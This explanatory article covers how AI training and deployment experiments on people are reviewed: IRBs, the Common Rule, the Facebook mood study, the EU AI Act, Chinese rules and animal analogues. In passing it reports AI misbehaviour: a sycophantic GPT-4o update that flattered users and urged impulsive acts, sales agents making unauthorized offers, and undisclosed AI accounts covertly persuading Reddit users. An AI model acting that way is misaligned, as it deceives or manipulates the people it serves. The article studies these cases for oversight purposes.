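# Oversight of AI training and deployment experiments on people

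## What AI experiments on people are and how research review works

An AI experiment on people is the training, testing or release of an AI system in a way that exposes people to it, in order to learn from the result. Companies, universities and governments run such experiments. The people involved include volunteers who have signed a consent form, but also customers, patients, forum members and pedestrians, many of whom never find out that they were part of an experiment.

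A review body is any group assigned to approve, monitor or stop such an experiment. The best documented type is the committee that reviews research on human subjects, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in most other places. Its rules grew out of medical and behavioral research, and much of the difficulty in overseeing AI experiments comes from how poorly those rules fit some of them.

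Most of these experiments take one or more of five forms. In a covert field study, researchers put an AI system among people in an ordinary setting without telling them. A University of Zurich team did this on Reddit, posting more than 1,500 comments from undisclosed AI accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analyzed the comments in *How Far Did They Go?*. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. If it then releases the new version but deliberately keeps some users on the old one, those users are a holdout group.

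When a developer trains a system on user feedback, it collects users' ratings of the system's answers and trains the next version to produce more of what they liked, so users supply the training material and are also the people exposed to the experiment. In a supervised pilot, an AI system does part of a professional's job while professionals check its work, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing. Trials on public roads put driverless cars into ordinary traffic, where other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians take part without being asked.

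### How they differ from a drug trial

An A/B test and a drug trial share a basic design. The experimenter decides in advance what to measure, randomly assigns people to a new treatment or a comparison, and compares the results. Some company experiments also have stopping rules, which specify in advance what results would require the experiment to pause or end. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a test of AI sales agents on 100 websites in which an agent had to pause on a site if more than 0.1% of its conversations there contained an offer the site had not authorized. That happened on two sites. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells one of the agents, and he does not claim external ethics approval for the test.

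AI experiments can be much larger than drug trials. A large drug trial enrolls tens of thousands of people, while Tannenbaum's experiment randomized 14.8 million website visitors between May and September 2026. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers a series of experiments at an online retailer, including one that compared standard human-written messages with a varied AI-generated set on 13.7 million consumers. The experiments are this large partly because the effects they measure are small. In July 2026 an online platform tested a language model that helps rank its recommendations, and *MetaStrategy* (2026) reports statistically significant gains of 1.5% to 3.1%. Each group received 1% of the platform's traffic, or millions of users. With only a few thousand users, gains of that size would have been very hard to distinguish from chance.

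That test lasted seven days. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba spent four weeks testing an AI assistant for its customer service staff, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The experiment ended on February 19, 2024, and the company gave the assistant to all its customer service agents the next day, whereas a new drug would have gone to a regulator at that point.

Unlike a drug, an AI system also often changes during a trial. Tannenbaum froze his model a week before the test began, which is good practice, though the agents' information on products and prices still refreshed every 24 hours. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Each update involved new training, and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.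 A safety result for one version is weaker evidence about the next, and results for individual adjustments are weaker evidence about the combined update.

Experiments can also affect people who never use the system. Alibaba randomized 5,940 members of staff, who handled about 2.56 million customer chats over four weeks. Whenever an agent had the assistant, its suggestions helped or harmed the customer too. Tannenbaum describes a less direct effect on hotel and rental sites, where a room booked by someone in one group is no longer available to anyone in another. Such effects distort the comparison between groups and reach people whom nobody enrolled.

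Even the people in an experiment may not know they are in it. At the online retailer, the AI ran mostly in the background, so users were less aware of it. A shopper who doesn't know that the ranking has changed can't report its effects, while someone in a drug trial knows they swallowed something and can report a side effect.

### How an ordinary ethics review runs

The American procedure is the easiest to follow because a federal regulation, the Common Rule, sets it out. The rule applies to research that most federal agencies fund or conduct, so a company spending its own money may fall outside it. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB must have at least five members. At least one must come from a scientific field and one from outside science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. A member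 with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

The researcher starts with an application. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) proposals*, Staats's guide for researchers who run randomized trials of social programs, lists the contents: the purpose in lay language, a step-by-step account of what a participant will go through, the recruitment material, the consent form exactly as people will see it, the eligibility rules, and the plans for protecting participants' data. The researcher also caps the number of participants and names every foreseeable risk with the safeguard against it. Staats warns that IRBs read the risks and safeguards very closely and may add risks that the researcher thinks remote.

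How closely a study is reviewed depends largely on whether it involves more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations and tests. Some minimal-risk research in listed categories is exempt from much of the process, although Staats stresses that the board decides this, not the researcher. Other minimal-risk studies get expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member reads the application alone and can approve the study but not reject it. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board, and applications are usually due about three weeks before. A majority of the members must be present, including a nonscientist, and approval requires a majority of those present.

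To approve a study, the board must find that its design keeps risks as low as sound research allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that participants are selected fairly, that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate and, where appropriate, that results are monitored for safety. Children and others who are easily pressured need additional safeguards. The board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. In judging the risks of a chatbot persuasion study, for example, a board that follows this rule would consider only the effects on participants, and could not reject the study merely because somebody might later use the findings to manipulate voters.

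When a study involves an AI system, the board may also lack basic facts about what it is approving. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics boards, notes that complete information may be unavailable when an algorithm is proprietary, and advises boards to consult someone who understands the system. The Common Rule allows this, but outside experts cannot vote. The framework also sorts projects by stage, from early development through validation to deployment, because the relevant questions change as a system develops.

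Researchers still have duties after the board approves a study. They must get the board's agreement before changing anything, even the contact details on the consent form, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants. According to Staats, they should report unanticipated problems to the board within two weeks, or within one week if the problem is also a serious adverse event, and the usual limit for an unexpected death is 48 hours. The board can suspend or end its approval if a study is associated with unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may block an approved study, but they may not authorize one without the board's approval. If a study needed review at a full board meeting, the board conducts a continuing review at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains.

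A seven-day A/B test could end before a one-week reporting deadline passed, and it would never reach a yearly review. The rule on changes creates the opposite problem, because a developer that adjusts its model every few days would need new approval each time. A board could probably avoid this by approving a range of model updates in advance, much as Staats advises researchers to include foreseeable variations in the original application. But it isn't obvious how to define that range for a language model.

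### The principles behind it

*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 is the oldest of the documents on which this procedure is based. It came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The first of its ten points makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Other points require that the results be for the good of society and unobtainable in any other way, that the experiment be based on animal experiments and existing knowledge, and that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Participants must be free to leave if continuing seems impossible to them, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage if injury, disability or death looks likely.

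The Nuremberg Code does not provide for a review committee. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment has a duty to ensure that each person consents, and none of them may delegate that duty with impunity. Taken literally, the Code's first point, which requires consent, would rule out all covert field studies and most A/B tests. The Common Rule is less strict and lets a review board waive consent under certain conditions.

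The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as a statement of principles for medical research and has revised it several times, most recently in October 2024. According to the WMA (2024), this revision increases protection for vulnerable populations, makes clinical trials more transparent and strengthens commitments to fairness and equity in research.

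American review boards draw most directly on the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a national commission set up under a 1974 law. The report, published by HHS as *Read the Belmont Report*, derives each practical requirement from a principle. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who can't, and it is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence is the obligation to avoid harm and to make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible, which is why boards weigh risks against benefits. The commission also wanted boards to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs how participants are selected. The commission's American example of injustice was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers observed the untreated disease in poor,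 rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

The commission also tried to separate research from practice. Practice is what a professional does solely for the good of a patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalizable knowledge, and an activity with any element of research should undergo review. A company's A/B test doesn't fit either definition well. It tests a hypothesis, but the company may want the answer only for its own product, and it is hardly acting solely for the user's good. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research, and it left the matter to a successor body.

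### An invented case: the companion chatbot

The following experiment is invented, and its numbers stay the same so that readers can follow it through every stage of review. A company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to much as they would to a friend, and it has 10 million users. The company wants to give 1 million of them a new version, trained on users' ratings, and compare them for eight weeks with 1 million who stay on the old version. Each group includes 40,000 people aged 13 to 17. Even without the experiment, about 2 in 10,000 users would have a mental health emergency in any eight weeks, or about 200 in each group.

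Because of that background rate, 200 emergencies among users of the new version would suggest harm only if they exceeded the number in the other group. A single terrible case, however well documented, might be one of the 200 that would have happened anyway. The experiment's size helps with this comparison. In a drug trial with 3,000 people in each group, researchers would expect fewer than one such emergency per group and could learn almost nothing about whether the treatment made them more common.

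OpenAI has trained a real model much as the developer trains the new version. As OpenAI describes its method, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For an April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 500 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable answers.

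OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

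User approval had helped train the model and clear it for release, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault that users liked. The developer of the hypothetical chatbot would have the same problem if it compared the two groups only on how much they liked their version or how long they talked to it. To learn whether the new version harms anyone, the developer would need a way to find out about the emergencies, most of which would happen outside the app.

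## Deciding whether an experiment needs review and who has authority

Under the Common Rule, an experiment needs IRB review only if it is research, the people in it are human subjects, no exemption applies, and the rule covers the organization that runs or funds it. If any of these conditions isn't met, federal law doesn't require review, however dangerous the experiment is. Anyone checking a decision not to review should find out which condition wasn't met, because a new partner or funder can make review necessary.

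### Is it research?

HHS's published rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." An A/B test is plainly systematic, but people disagree about the meaning of "generalizable," which the rule doesn't define. A narrow reading excludes tests that inform only one company's product.

Publication isn't part of the definition, although people often treat it as decisive. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center pointed out that a published experiment on Facebook's users attracts scrutiny that a private one escapes, even though the private one probably carries more risk and benefits society less, since the company keeps the findings.

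The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US health secretary, took a broader view of AI in its main statement on the subject, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). Some people had argued that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm does not aim at generalizable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this only where the algorithm would never be used beyond the original dataset. If the developer planned to apply it to a wider community, SACHRP considered the work equivalent to developing a diagnostic test and wanted the same oversight. Nearly every commercial model is meant for people outside its training data, so on this view much product development is research. But the committee was discussing data collection, and a company could reasonably reply that an A/B test of a finished product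 is different.

The rule also lists activities that do not count as research, including journalism, public health surveillance by a health authority, information gathering solely for criminal investigation, and authorized national security operations. A police force that tries an AI system on live cases may therefore fall outside the rule, though the exclusion fits less well if the force wants to learn whether such systems work in general.

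### Are the people human subjects?

A person can become a human subject in two ways. An investigator can obtain information about them through intervention or interaction and use it, or can obtain, use or generate identifiable private information about them without any contact. Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, so reordering a news feed or replacing the model behind a chatbot would qualify even if no researcher contacts the user. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and expected it to stay confidential. Conversations with a companion chatbot would probably be private, while posts on an open forum usually wouldn't be.

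SACHRP doubted that this line between public and private still means much when people must share information to take part in ordinary life. It also doubted that removing names protects anyone, because researchers can identify people by combining datasets. The rule requires federal agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and in October 2022 the committee said this was overdue.

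An experiment can affect people outside it, such as travelers who lose a hotel room to a participant. These people are not human subjects if the experimenter collects no information about them, so a board that considers only human subjects will overlook them.

### Are paid raters human subjects?

Many developers pay people to compare or score a model's answers, then train the model on those judgments. The developer interacts with these raters and uses information from them, but the definition requires information *about* them. A rater who marks one answer as more accurate than another is mostly providing information about the answers. Under the definition's plain wording, that rater looks more like a worker than a research subject.

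Raters become subjects of the research if the developer studies them, for example by recording their politics to explain why they disagree or by measuring how reading violent text for weeks affects them. They can also become subjects later, if a researcher uses stored ratings that identify the raters to study which kinds of people gave which scores.

SACHRP considered whether identifiable material, such as face images scraped from websites, is really "about" the people shown, and concluded that the rule's drafters had not intended anyone to ask that question. It did not address paid raters, but a board that extended its reasoning to them would treat many more of them as subjects. Some of their work would then be exempt as a "benign behavioral intervention," which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass the adults who agree to it. Scoring recipes for an hour could qualify,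 but scoring sexual or violent material for months could not. The rule does not settle whether paid raters in general are subjects, and it makes more sense for a board to decide by task than by job title.

### Does an exemption apply?

The rule has eight exempt categories, and several matter for AI. Research on normal educational practices in ordinary schools is exempt if it is unlikely to harm students' learning. This exemption might cover some trials of AI tutors. Surveys, educational tests and observation of public behavior are exempt under conditions that protect participants' identity or reputation, but observation of children's public behavior is exempt only if the investigators do not take part in the activity.

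A covert field study like the one on Reddit would fit none of these. Posting comments to change people's minds goes beyond observation, and the exemption for benign interventions requires participants to agree in advance, including to any planned deception.

A separate, broad exemption covers projects that a federal agency runs or supports to study public benefit programs, including procedures for getting benefits, as long as the agency lists the projects publicly before they begin. A trial of an AI system that screens benefit applications could go ahead under this exemption without IRB review, even though a wrong decision could leave someone without income.

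The exemption AI developers probably rely on most covers secondary research, which uses information collected for another purpose. It applies if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher never contacts the people it describes and records it so that nobody can readily identify them. SACHRP thought the exemption could cover much AI research. But the exemption predates the common use of AI and very large datasets, and the committee described much of the resulting work as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

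Review might not add much for the studies that remain. SACHRP expected IRBs to class most of them as minimal risk, give them expedited review and waive consent. It also noted that the rule against considering long-range effects applies to a study's risks but not to its benefits to society. The committee thought the most important harms of AI research fall on groups, through profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias, and that most IRBs would consider these harms outside their remit. It recommended that the health secretary reconsider identifiability, define public and private information more carefully, and set up ways for affected groups to be heard.

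These conclusions mainly concern people whose information ends up in a dataset. They are a poor guide to the risks of a live system that talks to someone every night, so a board shouldn't cite SACHRP's remarks on minimal risk to support a chatbot trial.

HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, though its recommendations are still online. It was one of 77 advisory boards the department disbanded that year, compared with two in fiscal 2024, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The federal office that oversees IRBs also shrank. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month* for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that the office had about 10 staff, when a full staff would be about 40, and that its director had been laid off. IRBs are now much less likely to get a federal answer to a hard question about AI.

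### Does the rule reach this organization?

The Common Rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. The head of an agency makes the final decision on whether a particular activity is covered, and can waive the requirements or extend them to other research under the agency's authority. According to Relias Media's *Special Report*, Facebook fell outside the rule in 2012 because it received no federal research money and was not seeking approval for a drug, biologic or medical device. But its collaborators worked at Cornell University, which was subject to federal rules.

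### The Facebook emotional contagion study

Facebook's experiment became the standard example of this problem, and Verma, the editor of the journal that published it, issued a public warning about it in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell coauthors, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who never meet face to face. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds.

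Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. One group saw fewer positive posts from friends and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Omitted posts remained visible on the friend's own page. Each group had its own comparison group, whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. The comparison groups had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding positive posts removed much more of the feed.

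The researchers counted emotional words in what the users wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Nobody measured how the users felt, so these averages can't show whether a few vulnerable people reacted badly.

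The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. But Princeton CITP (2014), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, noted that the terms of use did not mention research when the study took place. Kramer explained that the company wanted to test its worries that friends' happy posts made people feel left out and that gloomy ones drove them away. He apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused. The Princeton post argued that his response missed the point, because the researchers should not have been the ones to decide whether the benefits justified the risk to users.

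Cornell's IRB had not reviewed the experiment. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*, the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never the data. The IRB had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research. *PNAS*, which published the paper, normally requires compliance with the Common Rule. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule, and that the editors had considered publication appropriate. He was still concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out, but the journal did not retract the paper.

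### IRB laundering

In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), the law professor James Grimmelmann defined "IRB laundering" as a regulated institution outsourcing enough work to an unregulated one to evade IRB review and informed consent. He thought this arrangement threatened the whole system of review, and he considered preventing it the most urgent priority in this area.

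Whether Cornell's case fits depends partly on who did what, and the accounts conflict. A university spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Hancock and Guillory had joined initial discussions and helped analyze the results. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with analyzing the data. Kramer wrote that he had designed the experiment himself. According to VentureBeat, Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its IRB to review the study. She may well have been right about the law, but if Hancock and Guillory helped decide what to do to the users, a test based on who handled the data left out their most important contribution.

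A university board that receives a similar proposal should ask who chose the intervention, who can stop it, and whether the company would run it without the academics. If the company would go ahead anyway, the board can uphold the university's standards but probably can't protect the users. If the experiment exists because the academics proposed it, calling it the company's own research is hard to defend.

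### Laws that reach private companies

According to the Maryland Attorney General, the state's 2002 law applies the federal regulations to all research conducted in Maryland, whoever pays for it. The law also requires IRBs to give their minutes, with confidential material redacted, to anyone who asks, which helps people who have to judge a board's work. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* reproduces the section, which was still current in January 2025.

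The other conditions still apply in Maryland. The state takes its definitions of "research" and "human subject" from the federal regulations, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements*, and the Maryland Attorney General concluded that the federal exemptions also apply. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research. But under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general may not duplicate federal enforcement or sue after a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted.

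Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had both broken this law. OkCupid had deliberately matched some users with people it considered incompatible. Facebook replied that the law did not apply to it. *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, sided with Facebook, arguing that the company wanted to improve its service rather than produce generalizable knowledge. The article objected that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a company would need an IRB to compare two headlines, survey a film audience or run a cola taste test.

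Two of those examples are weak because the federal rule exempts taste tests and most surveys, and Maryland kept both exemptions. The headline test is a better example, because readers don't agree to it in advance and no exemption clearly fits.

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a test needs approval depends mainly on what the system is for, and much less on whether the test counts as research. Article 60 covers real-world tests, outside a regulatory sandbox, of AI systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Before the test, the provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once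 for six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must report serious incidents. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before the test. The provider must explain the test's purpose, its duration, any possible inconvenience, the right to leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test, provided the test does not harm participants and the provider deletes their personal data afterward.

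Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations and extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. A review body needs to check the consolidated text that applies on the date the test begins.

China makes the organization doing the research responsible for its ethics review. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures for ethics review that took effect on December 1, 2023. The measures apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, and cover research with human participants, including research that uses personal information. An organization working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the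 organization, and should normally decide within 30 days.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health, and algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. Facebook's experiment would have been an obvious candidate. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI, which keep the committee model. But a company's committee still reviews its own employer's project, and a company might argue that routine product tuning isn't a scientific activity.

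Even where a government runs the experiment, authority may be unclear, as the dispute over who should have reviewed Utah's AI prescribing pilot shows.

### Should companies have their own review boards?

A company outside these laws can set up a board voluntarily or hire a commercial IRB, which reviews studies for a fee. Facebook announced an internal process in October 2014, with closer review for research on particular groups or on deeply personal subjects such as emotions. Its panel of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff was better than leaving the decision to the person who designed the experiment, but every member worked for the company that wanted the results. Even the Common Rule's modest standard requires one member with no tie to the institution.

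The practical objection to sending every experiment to a full board is that there are too many. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have worked on large testing programs, report that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, or about 400 every working day. A board that spent five minutes on each would need 33 hours to review one day's tests. Most such tests change something like a color or a button shape, and the effects are typically below 1%. Reviewing them all would stall ordinary product work and leave the board too little time for the few that matter.

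*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarizes literature in which critics find IRBs bureaucratic, inefficient and highly inconsistent, although surveys suggest that people generally regard them as necessary.

In the 2015 op-ed *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Christopher Chabris asked why people accept a company imposing an untested product on everyone but object when it compares two versions. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion" and developed the idea in a law journal article, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). When Facebook launched, for example, nobody knew how it would affect users' moods. If only the comparison triggers review, a company can avoid oversight by not measuring the effects of what it releases. Criticism may also lead companies to keep running experiments but stop publishing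 them, a risk that an expert quoted by Relias Media raised at the time.

This is a good argument against treating a comparison as suspicious in itself. The argument is much weaker when the company has reason to think one version is worse, as OkCupid did when it recommended poor matches. It also doesn't show that the untested release should be exempt from review.

A company board would do better to select changes for review by how they might affect people, regardless of whether the company calls them tests or launches. Color changes could go ahead under a standing rule. The board would examine changes meant to alter users' emotions or beliefs, changes that affect children or health, and any version that staff expect to be worse for users. Someone outside the product team would have to decide which changes need review, and the board would need the power to stop a release. Without that power,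 its position would be much like that of OpenAI's expert testers in April 2025, who noticed that something was off about a GPT-4o update that the company then released anyway.

### Who could claim the companion chatbot?

If the Common Rule applied, which is a separate question, all 2 million people in the invented companion chatbot experiment would be human subjects, because the company changes what they use or holds it fixed and analyzes how they respond. The exemption for benign interventions covers only adults and requires prior agreement, so the 80,000 teenagers and the lack of agreement would each rule it out.

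| Regime | Does it reach the experiment? | Body with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | No, if the company pays for the test itself and no federal agency regulates it | None |
| Common Rule, with a university partner | Possibly, depending on what the academics do | The university's IRB |
| Maryland law | Only if the test is conducted in Maryland and seeks generalizable knowledge | An IRB, with the attorney general able to seek an injunction |
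| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Probably not, since companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list | None under this article |
| China's 2023 measures | Probably, if the company does the work in China | The company's ethics committee, possibly followed by outside experts |
| Company policy | Only if the company chooses | An internal board or a commercial IRB |

Small changes to the plan would change these answers. If the company marketed the chatbot as a treatment for depression, the US Food and Drug Administration, which has its own rules on consent and IRBs, might regulate it as a medical device. If the new version inferred users' emotions from their voices, it could count as emotion recognition, which is on the EU's high-risk list. The provider would then need an approved plan and the consent of the people in the test. If a professor helped design the comparison and hoped to publish it, the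 university's IRB would have to decide whether the professor was "engaged" in the research, the same question Cornell's board faced.

The company could also drop the comparison and give the new version to all 10 million users at once. That would make the activity look less like research and weaken any claim under Maryland's law. But about 2,000 of those users would have a mental health emergency in the next eight weeks even without the update, and the company would have no group on the old version to show whether the update had caused more.

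## Judging whether animals or simulated people can stand in for human testing

Before anyone tests an AI system on people, a review body should see what the developer has already learned by other means. *The Nuremberg Code* requires this prior knowledge, including animal results and knowledge of the disease "or other problem under study." The Declaration of Helsinki calls for adequate laboratory work and, where appropriate, animal experiments. The qualifier "where appropriate" matters for AI because animal experiments would not be informative for many systems.

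The Code also rules out human experiments whose results another method could produce, so researchers shouldn't use people to answer a question that an animal, a simulated person or a computer model could answer. These stand-ins are called analogues. A developer may offer results from an analogue as evidence that a human test is safe enough to begin. If it wants to skip the human test and go straight to release, it needs much better evidence.

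Knowledge of the problem also includes facts about the people involved. In the hypothetical companion chatbot case, the most useful fact is the background rate of mental health emergencies. A developer that hadn't worked out this rate wouldn't be ready to run the comparison, however many simulations it had completed.

### What animals can show about AI

Animals are most useful when an AI system acts directly on the body. An adaptive brain implant, for example, records electrical activity in the brain and uses an algorithm to adjust the stimulation it delivers. Researchers can test in an animal whether the electrodes damage tissue and whether the algorithm ever gets into a loop of increasing stimulation. They can also corrupt the signal on purpose to see what the device does, and examine the brain afterward. But an animal can't describe a change in its mood or its sense of who it is. An algorithm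 adapted to a monkey's brain signals will also have to adapt again to a person's, so animal results are probably a better guide to the hardware and its safety limits than to the algorithm a patient will end up with.

Automated insulin delivery is a similar case. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In an "artificial pancreas," a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm chooses a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. Too large a dose causes low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can kill. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* tests one such algorithm on rats. It argues that no simulation can include every disturbance a real system will meet, so researchers must check simulated results in living animals before human trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a different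 view since 2008.

Animals can't stand in for people in chatbot tests, because chatbots affect people through language and through what people believe about them. An animal can't be persuaded by an argument, or put off seeing a doctor because a program sounded confident. Animal research on reward might help explain why unpredictable notifications keep people checking an app, but it can't predict how many users of a particular companion chatbot will drop their friends. A board has no reason to ask for animal evidence on persuasion, emotional dependence or misplaced trust just because the Code mentions it.

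### The TGN1412 trial

Animal tests can fail to reveal a catastrophic human reaction even to a drug, where animals share much of the relevant biology with people. The company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. CD28 normally adds to the signal a T cell gets when it recognizes a target. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, the drug stimulated CD28 so strongly that T cells needed very little of the usual signal to become active.

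Based on mouse studies, researchers expected the drug to mainly produce regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Monkeys received up to 500 times the planned human dose without adverse effects, according to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). On March 13, 2006, researchers in London gave the drug to six healthy young men at about the same time. Within minutes the men became severely ill as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, molecules that drive inflammation. All six were in intensive care within 16 hours, and at least four suffered damage to several organs. They all survived, some with permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design.

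It took six years to work out why the animal tests had failed. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the CD28 receptor, which had been suspected of differing slightly between monkeys and humans, was identical to the human version in 25 monkeys from the two species used in testing. The drug bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the calcium response that follows activation. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the type of memory T cell that caused the reaction in the volunteers does not carry CD28 in these monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006. *Living in LALA land* adds that the other end of the antibody, which attaches to different receptors, also played a part that scientists seem to have underestimated.

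The harm came from cells that carry the receptor in people but not in the monkeys. Anyone judging the monkeys by resemblance would still have called them an excellent analogue, because they had the right receptor and the drug attached to it.

*TGN1412*, a review of the trial, says that low-level cytokine release in the monkeys should have prompted more caution, and criticizes the developers for doing too few tests on human cells. It also faults the starting dose, which they calculated as a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals. This method assumes that animals and people react in the same way, only at different doses, so a 500-fold margin offers no protection if monkeys lack the dangerous reaction altogether.

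The FDA is more hopeful in its report, which states that laboratory tests with human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But the title of a paper cited in the same passage, by Vessillier and colleagues, calls whole-blood tests "poorly predictive" for TGN1412. Human cells may still be a better guide than monkeys for this kind of drug. A board would need to know which test the developer used and whether it would have predicted the reaction to TGN1412.

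### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a plan to replace animal tests step by step with computer models, tests on cells, and "organs on chips," small devices in which human cells imitate an organ. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). For now it encourages companies to submit results from the new methods alongside their animal data, which should help show how well the two agree.

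The plan started with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412. Developing one typically takes 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. Under draft guidance from December 2025, a company can skip the usual six-month primate study if it combines a three-month study with a broader assessment of the risks, and in some cases it can avoid primates entirely. The agency looks at whether several kinds of evidence together are good enough, and doesn't expect any single method to reproduce an animal study.

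Draft guidance from March 2026 sets out four principles for judging a new method. The developer must define the method's regulatory purpose and show that the method is relevant to human biology, works reliably, and can support the decision at hand. The guidance is for drugs, but a board could ask the same of a company that offers simulated chatbot users. Defining the purpose probably matters most, because a simulation good enough to compare two wordings of a warning may be useless for estimating how often emergencies occur.

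In its first-year report, the agency rates all eight of the plan's goals as achieved or exceeded, even though only the foundation exists for one of them, an open-access database of toxicity results. The agency also acknowledges that validated alternatives are available for some dangers, such as skin sensitization, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to development.

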